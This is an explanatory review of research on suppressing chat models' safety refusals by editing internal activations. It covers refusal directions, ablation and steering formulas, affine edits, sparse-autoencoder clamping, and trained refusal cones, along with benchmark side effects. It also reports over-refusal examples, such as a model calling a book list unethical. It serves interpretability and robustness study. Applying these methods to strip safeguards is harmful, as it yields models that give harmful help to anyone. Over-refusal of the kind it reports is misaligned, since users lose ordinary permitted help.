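# Suppressing safety refusals by changing a language model's internal features: how selective and how reliable it is

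## How models refuse, and what it means to change refusal from inside

A chat model is a large language model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nearly all chat models refuse some requests. For example, when a user asks for help building a bomb, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it can't assist. Refusal here means any response in which the model declines a request, whether for safety or for another reason. For instance, the question may have no answer, or the model may lack the information.

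Researchers can weaken refusal by altering the numbers a model computes while it processes text, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model. In the best-known example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in thirteen open chat models by removing one direction from those numbers. Such an intervention is fairly easy to perform but hard to evaluate. A model that has stopped refusing may have lost only that behaviour, or it may have lost many other abilities too. An intervention that works on one set of prompts, or in one model, may also have much less effect on another.

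### Where refusals come from

A developer starts with a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text, then trains it on examples of good replies. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes each example reply more probable given its prompt. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making these pairs about 5% of the training examples is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the training objective as a weighted sum, with one term for refusing harmful prompts and one for answering benign prompts. More weight on the refusal term makes the model safer but may make it less useful, partly because it refuses harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

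Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. At OpenAI, the score used to depend on whether the model had complied or refused correctly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained this way can refuse or comply depending on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework compound, but refused a blunter version of the same question. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score. A clearly unsafe reply now gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial, high-level answer can still score well. This makes refusal harder to measure, because a reply can be part refusal and part help.

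Developers also put safeguards around a model. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a system that passes queries on some topics to a less capable model. Experiments on a network's internals test the refusals that training has built into its weights (the network's learned numbers), not these external safeguards.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it starts with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table, and it passes this vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network) transforms the information at the position itself. Both add their output to the running vector and leave the rest of it in place. If x is the vector at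 the start of a layer, then, leaving out some technical detail,

x̃ = x + Attn(x), and x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃),

where Attn also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. The running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, but the stream itself does no computation. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. An edit at one layer therefore carries forward, but a later layer can write back what the edit removed.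 For this reason Arditi and colleagues repeated their removal at every layer and token position.

Chat models receive the user's message wrapped in a template that puts fixed marker tokens after it. Researchers often record activations at these last positions, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply.

### Concepts as directions

The individual numbers in an activation have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look at directions in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as such directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats. Different cats produce activations that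 lie far along the directions for furriness and pointy ears, so those activations are close together. The distance an activation extends along a direction is its projection, which researchers use to estimate how strongly the concept is present.

The first assumption usually comes with a second, which is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out this hypothesis, which relies on the fact that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Because nearly perpendicular directions still overlap slightly, removing one also removes a little of every concept whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to it. This is one simple way for side effects to arise.

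How literally to take the linear representation hypothesis is still an open question. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, lists experiments that found linear structure inside models and theoretical work that derives it from training on next-token prediction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Research on refusal doesn't need to settle this question, as long as it distinguishes prediction from causation. A direction may predict very well which prompts a model will refuse without helping to cause the refusal, so researchers have to change the direction and look at the output to find out whether it does.

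### Finding, removing and adding a direction

Difference-in-means is the usual way to estimate a refusal direction. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The subtraction captures any average difference between the two sets, including a dangerous topic or a threatening tone. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", and they use the term "refusal direction" only to describe the effect.

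Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx.

The product r̂ᵀx is a single number, the projection of x onto r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the component of x along r̂, which the formula subtracts from x.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr.

A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α pushes it away. The size of α means different things in different papers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) scales r to length 1 before multiplying it by α, while Arditi and colleagues add the full difference between the means once.

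Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that the mean activation is (4,5) for harmful prompts and (1,1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3,4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6,0.8). If a new prompt has activation x = (5,5), its projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6,0.8) = (4.2,5.6) and leaves (0.8,−0.6), which has a projection of zero. Steering with α = −1 instead gives (5,5) − (3,4) = (2,1), which still has a projection of 2. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, here 5 units, whereas ablation removes each activation's entire component along r̂.

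Ablation also changes the activations of harmless prompts. Their mean, (1,1), has a projection of 1.4 and moves to (0.16,−0.12), the same point as the harmful mean, (4,5). This removes the average difference between the two groups, as intended, but the harmless activations now have a projection of zero where the later layers normally receive 1.4. Whether this matters depends on what else the model uses the direction for, which we can't determine from the formula.

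### Sparse autoencoders

Difference-in-means yields one contrast between two piles of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to break activations into finer parts without choosing the contrast in advance. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of numbers f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

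f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the vectors b, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. It also penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

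The autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, so the original activation x equals the rebuilt activation x̂ plus a remainder e. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that e holds everything the features failed to capture, and that much of it is predictable from the original activation, so it is not just noise. If part of what produces refusal is in e, editing the features at that layer will leave that part unchanged.

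To intervene, researchers clamp a feature, meaning that they fix its strength at a chosen value c and leave e and the other features unchanged. Writing fᵢ for the feature's original strength and dᵢ for its decoder direction, the result is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Zeroing is the case c = 0, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ. It changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, whereas directional ablation changes every activation with any component along r̂. Clamping to a negative value subtracts the feature's direction even where the feature is inactive, so it behaves more like steering.

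The effect of clamping a feature depends heavily on the strength of the clamp. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They generally had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results, possibly because related features normally act together and they were changing only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

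### What the measures catch and what they miss

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model refuses. The simplest way to compute it is to search responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", as Arditi and colleagues did for one of their two scores. This works well with some models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without any explanation and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a phrase list will miss some of their refusals. A worse problem for intervention experiments is that phrase matching counts nonsense as a successful suppression of refusal, because nonsense contains no apology.

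The harmful-compliance rate, often called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A judge, usually another model, labels each response, and judges disagree. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with two judges. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On a hate-speech benchmark, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly over responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Many of these unmodified models rarely complied, so borderline responses strongly affected the comparison. Removing refusal should produce more clear cases, but a tenfold gap between judges is a reason to distrust small differences. A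 judge may also label a garbled response harmful because of the words in it, so some later experiments check coherence separately.

Benchmarks for over-refusal use harmless prompts that contain alarming words. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama-2 declined to give advice on harming any living being, "including a Python process". Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B's rates were 40.70% and 11.70%. An experimenter who lowers refusal therefore has to measure both rates.

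Researchers check general ability by comparing scores on standard tests before and after the change. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps. A stable MMLU score is limited evidence that the model is undamaged, because a model can pick the right letter without being able to write a coherent page, and most of the questions are unrelated to anything it would refuse. GSM8K is more demanding, since one wrong step usually spoils the answer, but it tests a narrow skill. Arditi and colleagues considered every coherence measure they used flawed in some way, so they reported several.

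Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. If perplexity on ordinary prose rises after an intervention, the intervention has probably damaged the model. But perplexity may hardly move if the change shows up only in conversation. It can also be misleading when measured on the model's own output, because one word repeated endlessly is easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

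KL divergence compares the changed model with the original directly. If the original gives the next token t the probability p(t) and the changed model gives it q(t), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

with the sum over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree completely. If there were only two possible tokens and the probabilities went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, it would be about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). On harmless prompts it should stay close to zero. On harmful prompts a successful intervention has to change the probabilities, so a high value there is no sign of a fault. KL divergence gives the amount of change and leaves its nature open. A model that has become curt and a model that has become confused could get the same number.

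### Two kinds of broad collapse

An intervention is selective to the extent that it changes the targeted refusals without affecting other refusals, responses to harmless requests or general ability. It can fail to be selective in two ways, both called broad collapse. The model may stop refusing anything while remaining fluent and competent, or it may lose general ability or coherence. The invented figures below, each out of 100 prompts, show how the cases differ.

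| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Readable harmful answers | Unanswerable questions declined | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 3 | 80 | 70 |
| Selective change | 10 | 82 | 78 | 69 |
| All refusals lost | 8 | 84 | 6 | 69 |
| General breakdown | 4 | 9 | 5 | 12 |

The broken model refuses the fewest harmful prompts of the three changed versions, so it looks the most successful by that measure alone. The count of readable harmful answers and the arithmetic score both show that it is broken. Neither measure distinguishes the selective change from the loss of all refusals, because a model that confidently answers unanswerable questions can still write fluently and do arithmetic. Distinguishing those two requires a test of other refusals, such as refusals to answer unanswerable questions.

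Some evidence suggests that suppressing safety refusals need not remove every other refusal too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using a direction for each. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more of the prompts they would otherwise have answered, though the size of the increase varied widely between model families. In a worked example, the component specific to knowledge made the model talk more about not knowing, and the component specific to safety made it talk more about safety. The two kinds of refusal therefore appear to be at least partly separate inside the network. However, these experiments added refusals, so they don't show that one kind can be removed while the other is kept.

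### Why researchers do this, and the risk

Researchers change refusal from inside partly to learn how a network computes it. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 forum post that previewed the Arditi paper, describes how the team first searched for a circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads responsible for refusal, and found only rough outlines. The team then turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful prompt trigger one intermediate "should refuse" feature. If so, erasing this feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

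The same interventions test how robust safety training is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods in three models. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusal correctable by small edits.

Others hope to reduce unwanted refusals. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tests whether a direction derived from generic harmful requests, excluding all suicide and self-harm prompts, predicts when models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. If both kinds of refusal share a mechanism, reducing one may also reduce the other, and the developer of a support service would want to know that before trying to reduce either.

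Anyone who can download a model's weights can perform these interventions and can make the change permanent by editing the weights. Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing their method did not substantially alter the risk of releasing weights, since further training on harmful examples was already known to undo safety training cheaply. Their argument addresses only the risk added by one method, not the total risk. They expected misuse to matter more as models became more capable. A company can keep filters around a model it runs on its own servers, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

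## One refusal direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a single direction controls refusal across many harmful topics in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (learned numbers). Most later experiments on refusal borrow from this design.

### Choosing the direction

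For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means at every layer, for each of the template tokens that follow the user's message. This gives 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They compared the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind. Beforehand, they removed harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse and harmless prompts that it was inclined to refuse, so the directions come from clear cases.

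For each candidate direction, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing harmful prompts with the direction ablated, and harmless prompts with it added. They also measured the KL divergence that ablation caused on harmless prompts. They discarded every candidate that failed to induce refusal when added or had a divergence of 0.1 or more. From the rest, they chose the one that left the least refusal after ablation.

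This procedure looks only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and counts refusal as likely when the model favours words that usually start its refusals, such as "I" or "As". In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) object that this mistakes "I can do that!" for a refusal and misses a reply beginning "Here's why I cannot help". They chose directions without a list of refusal words, by looking for the candidate whose removal made activations on harmful prompts most like those on harmless prompts, and whose addition made activations on harmless prompts most like those on harmful ones. Their directions generally worked about as well as those chosen with the word list, so the main result does not seem to depend on the list.

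### Removing and adding the direction

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, on topics such as fraud, malware, harassment and privacy. Arditi and colleagues scored the responses in two ways. The refusal score comes from phrase matching, and the safety score is the share of responses that Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier labels safe.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of these instructions. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Ninety-nine of the 100 responses had no refusal phrase, but only 85 were classified as unsafe, so at least 14 had no refusal phrase and were still classified as safe. With 100 prompts, the safety score of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

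For the opposite test, they added the direction at one layer and gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. The models began to refuse them. In one example from the preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

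In a comment on the preview, Arditi argued that the safety score gives a crude check on whether the unsafe responses were nonsense. A model that only repeats the word "turtle" has stopped refusing, but a classifier should still call its output safe. A large fall in the safety score would therefore mean that the model was writing harmful text.

Later evidence makes this check look less dependable. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, ran two classifiers on 120 degenerate outputs from Gemma 2 9B, most of them repetitive. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier labeled 1.7% of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% harmful. Arditi and colleagues used the earlier Llama Guard 2, which may behave differently. Still, a low safety score isn't enough to show that a model is coherent, so the capability tests matter more as evidence of coherence.

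### In what sense the direction is necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, meaning that the models mostly stopped refusing the test prompts once they could no longer represent it. They also call it sufficient, meaning that adding it made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered. The rest of the network still had to turn that signal into an apology with reasons.

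An earlier experiment found components that were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it. *Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 forum post, studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The experimenters recorded the outputs of six heads in Llama 2 7B while it processed a harmful prompt, then inserted them while it processed a harmless one. With those outputs doubled, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. But when the experimenters disabled the same six heads on a harmful prompt, the model still refused strongly, presumably because other parts of the network could also trigger refusal. A direction in the residual stream is a better place to intervene because every part of the network writes to that stream, so one edit can change a signal that comes from several sources.

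Arditi and colleagues discarded candidate directions that failed to induce refusal, so their evidence that the direction is sufficient to induce refusal is partly a result of how they selected it. In a cleaner test, reported in the preview post, the team chose directions only for their ability to suppress refusal, and those directions still induced it on 128 harmless instructions. This is a good reason to believe that the same direction can both suppress and induce refusal.

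The direction may represent danger more generally, and the experiment doesn't show that it serves only refusal. Later searches found other directions that work, so this one isn't unique. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method relies on heuristics and call the result an "existence proof".

When Dang and Ngo ablated a random direction in three models, compliance with harmful requests stayed at its original level. This helps to rule out the possibility that any edit of this kind would suppress refusal. However, they edited only the last layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues edited every layer. The control is also fairly weak because an activation with thousands of dimensions has only a tiny component along a typical random direction, so removing it hardly disturbs the model.

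### Effects on capability and coherence

Before testing general ability, Arditi and colleagues edited the models' weights so that no part of the network could add anything along the refusal direction. This is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction from the activations, because the residual stream is the sum of what the parts write to it, and removing the component along that direction from every term removes it from the total.

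They then compared the edited and original models on several standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and the school science questions in ARC. The changes were mostly small. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Yi 34B lost more on MMLU, falling from 74.9% to 73.5%. On the tests other than TruthfulQA, only some scores from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were outside the original model's 99% confidence interval.

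By contrast, every edited model scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common false beliefs. The drops ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Llama 3 70B, which had barely changed on the other tests, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA is close to the subject matter of refusals, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also point out that models lose accuracy on this test when further training undoes their safety training, so the drop isn't unique to ablation. The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for selectivity. Truthfully answering a question about a conspiracy theory isn't a refusal, so if removing the direction makes such answers less accurate, the direction affects how the model handles doubtful claims as well as whether it declines requests. The loss is modest,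 at most 5.9 points, but it appears in all 13 models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

They measured coherence with cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Steering away from refusal by subtracting the full difference between the means damaged prediction on harmless text more than ablation did. A plot of the activations suggests this is because ablation left harmless activations close to where they normally are, while subtraction moved them away. Arditi also reported informally that subtracting the direction at particular layers did not consistently suppress refusal while keeping the model coherent.

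### How much of the selectivity comes from selection

The side effects are small partly because Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction with a KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless prompts, even if it suppressed refusal perfectly. That limit is fairly strict. If there were only two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a shift to about 0.72 and 0.28 would reach it.

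The result is still informative because the selection procedure can only succeed if a suitable direction exists, and Arditi and colleagues found one in every model they tried. When Siu and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a newer model, it did not converge. The result shows that each of the 13 models had at least one direction whose removal suppressed refusal with little effect on the first token of harmless replies. Removing the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts may still do harm when that difference is measured elsewhere in the model.

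The MMLU, ARC and GSM8K scores were not used in the selection, which makes them better evidence. But they can stay nearly the same even when a model's answers change a lot. Dang and Ngo tested eight models, and their edits, again at the last layer only, never changed MMLU by more than 0.7 points. Yet in Gemma 2 2B, after ordinary ablation, 88% of the answers to harmless open-ended requests were less than half similar to the originals by a string-matching measure. The changed answers were not necessarily worse, and in most of their comparisons a judge model did not strongly favor either version.

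The larger gap is that Arditi and colleagues evaluated refusals only on harmful topics. They did not systematically check whether the edited models would still decline to answer a question with no answer, or admit that they lacked information. Their results therefore don't show whether the edit removed only refusals of harmful requests or all refusals. This matters because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* later found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal.

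In some models, the effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The team wrote in the preview that they weren't certain the finding would hold for future models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares older and newer releases and finds no uniform trend.

### Zero as a reference point

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) question whether zero is the right value. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and even harmless requests may produce a sizeable component along the direction, so a component of zero may not represent the absence of a reason to refuse.

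Their alternative is to reset the component to its average value on harmless prompts. If μ₋ is the mean activation on harmless prompts, then

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ₋.

The function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The constant is the last term, and ordinary ablation is the special case where it is zero.

In the earlier example, ablation moved the activation (5,5) to (0.8,−0.6). The harmless mean, (1,1), has a component of 1.4 along r̂, so the affine version adds back 1.4 × (0.6,0.8) = (0.84,1.12), which gives (1.64,0.52). Unlike ablation, this version leaves the harmless mean unchanged, though it can still move individual harmless prompts. For a prompt with activation (2,1), it lowers the component along r̂ from 2 to 1.4. That is a smaller change than lowering it to zero, but the edit still erases the differences between harmless prompts along this direction.

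Marshall and colleagues also add an adjustable amount αr. Whatever the component's starting value, it becomes the harmless average at α = 0 and the harmful average at α = 1. In the example, these values are 1.4 and 6.4. With plain steering, the final value depends on the prompt. In the preview post, the team induced refusal by setting the component to its average on harmful prompts, which is equivalent to α = 1. To suppress refusal, they set the component to zero.

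Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether each response was a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the edit controlled refusal more consistently than plain steering. With plain steering, the model refused a harmless question about changing careers at α = 1, as intended, but it still refused a request for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) at α = 0, because that setting leaves the model unchanged. With the affine edit, it answered both requests at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. The edit worked best in this model at α values of about −0.5 and 1.5, slightly beyond the 0 and 1 that the theory gives. Some other models were hard to control by any method, and editing at a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or produced nonsense.

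Their most dramatic result came from a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using the attention described earlier. Ordinary ablation reduced its output to strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit produced readable text from the same prompt. After inspecting the activations, Marshall and colleagues concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. This fits the plot from Arditi and colleagues, in which ablation hardly moved harmless activations. Zero seems to have been a reasonable reference point for the models in which ablation worked well, but it may not be for others. The evidence on RWKV is thin, however. Marshall and colleagues present a sample response, and their judge labelled refusals without scoring the quality of the answers.

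Dang and Ngo found a similar problem in ordinary chat models at the last layer, where activations cluster around a shared average far from zero. If the refusal direction overlaps with that average, ablation changes ordinary text as well as refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest overlap of their eight models, ablation produced degenerate output on 50% of prompts. Resetting to the harmless average did not fully fix the problem. On harmless requests to the same model, a judge preferred the original answer in 28% of cases and the edited answer in 4.5%.

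Which edit is more effective also varies by model. Siu and colleagues, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge, found that the affine edit raised harmful compliance in Gemma 2 9B to 78%, compared with about 47% for ordinary ablation. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the affine edit reached 57% and ablation about 88%. The affine edit changed one layer while ablation changed all of them, so these differences can't be attributed to the choice of reference point alone. The Gemma figures need extra caution because of how Llama Guard 3 labelled degenerate text from that model.

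Siu and colleagues also took models that rarely refused, some of which they had ablated themselves, and used the affine edit to push them back towards refusal. On either account, a larger α should produce more refusal, but in every model they tried, the effect reversed at some point. In the ablated Gemma 2 9B, α = 1 reduced harmful compliance, while at α = 2 and α = 3 the model complied with more harmful requests than it had before they added anything. They conclude that refusal in such models is neither linear nor affine, or else the difference in means fails to capture the structure that produces it.

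## Directions found by training, and cones of refusal

Difference-in-means does not measure the effects of removing the direction it finds, so Arditi and colleagues had to check each candidate for side effects afterwards. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a direction by training, with small side effects as one of the training goals. They also found many directions that work, which makes it harder to say what a successful intervention reveals about how a model refuses.

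### Training a direction

Wollschläger and colleagues start from two properties that a refusal direction should have. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its behavior on harmless prompts.

The search starts from a random direction and leaves the model's weights alone. At each step the procedure measures how far the direction falls short of the two properties, and adjusts the direction slightly to reduce the shortfall. This shortfall, the loss, has three terms:

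L = λ₁L_ablation + λ₂L_addition + λ₃L_retain.

The λs set the weight of each term. The ablation term is small when the model, with the direction ablated, gives a high probability to a prepared answer to a harmful prompt. The addition term is small when the model, with the direction added, gives a high probability to a prepared refusal of a harmless prompt. The retain term is the KL divergence between the ablated model and the original on harmless prompts. It penalizes any change on those prompts, so the search also optimizes for selectivity.

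Arditi and colleagues had used KL divergence only as a cutoff, measured on the first token of the reply. The retain term reduces the divergence throughout training and covers about 30 tokens.

The ablation and addition terms are both necessary. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction for Llama 3 8B on the addition term alone, ablating that direction produced harmful compliance on only about 20% of prompts, compared with over 80% when they balanced the two terms. Adding a direction can therefore be good at inducing refusal even if ablating it does not suppress refusal well. Arditi's team had found that directions that suppress refusal when ablated can also induce it when added.

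The trained directions depend partly on the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers and refusals by ablating and adding that direction, so training favors new directions that reproduce its effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Side effects at similar strength

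They compared the two kinds of direction in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating either kind suppressed refusal about equally well. On JailbreakBench, harmful compliance in Gemma 2 9B was 79.1% with the difference-in-means direction and 76.8% with the trained one. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 79.7% and 80.3%. This makes the comparison of side effects reasonably fair, since we would expect a much weaker edit to do less damage anyway.

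The clearest difference was on TruthfulQA, the test on which every model in the Arditi experiment had lost accuracy.

| Model | Original score | Difference-in-means ablated | Trained direction ablated | Share of the drop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
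| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

Wollschläger and colleagues describe this as 40% less error on average. "Error" here means the drop from the original score, not the number of mistakes the model makes. In Gemma 2 9B, that drop shrinks from 8.3 points to 4.4.

So much of the TruthfulQA loss can be avoided while still suppressing refusal. The rest is harder to interpret. Refusal and caution about false claims may share some mechanisms. But the retain term preserves the model's behavior only on the kinds of prompt it covers, and the harmless prompts in training were everyday instructions, so a wider set might have reduced the loss further.

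On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, the trained direction usually changed scores less than the difference-in-means direction did, though most of these changes were small. The MMLU results for the Gemma models are weak evidence either way, because the unmodified 2B and 9B versions had little measured ability to lose. They scored 30.5% and 34.8% in this setup, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

In Qwen 2.5 3B, they also varied the weight on the retain term. Increasing it lessened the damage to benchmark scores and at first barely reduced compliance with harmful requests, but past a certain weight compliance fell sharply. At least in this model, the search could only partly separate refusal from other behavior.

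Wollschläger and colleagues also added each direction to Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths and recorded how often the model refused harmful prompts and prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. At any given level of over-refusal, the trained direction produced at least as many refusals of harmful prompts. This is encouraging for strengthening refusal, but the result comes from one small model and the test didn't involve removing the directions.

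In many models, especially those in the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate difference-in-means directions had side effects above the limit Arditi and colleagues set. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token position gave a direction that induced refusal and stayed under the limit.

### Cones of refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether whole regions of activation space control refusal. They trained several perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N together and considered every combination

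r = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_Nb_N, with no c below zero and at least one above it.

The set of these combinations is a cone. If b₁ = (1,0) and b₂ = (0,1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6,0.8) but not (0.6,−0.8). A negative coefficient would subtract a direction that strengthens refusal, which would work against the others. Every direction in a refusal cone should have the two properties, so the training procedure applied the three loss terms to random directions from inside the cone as well as to the basis directions.

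Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In the Qwen 2.5 models, however, the worst directions in the cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B the decline was marked at five dimensions. The size of a cone therefore depends partly on how weak a direction can be and still count. The researchers suggest that larger models support larger cones because their residual streams have more dimensions, with 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

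Different directions in a cone seem to affect somewhat different prompts, so trying several gives a limited advantage. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues drew a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. As a control, they generated the same number of replies with a single trained direction, choosing words with some randomness. The cone did better with few attempts, but with many, random variation in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

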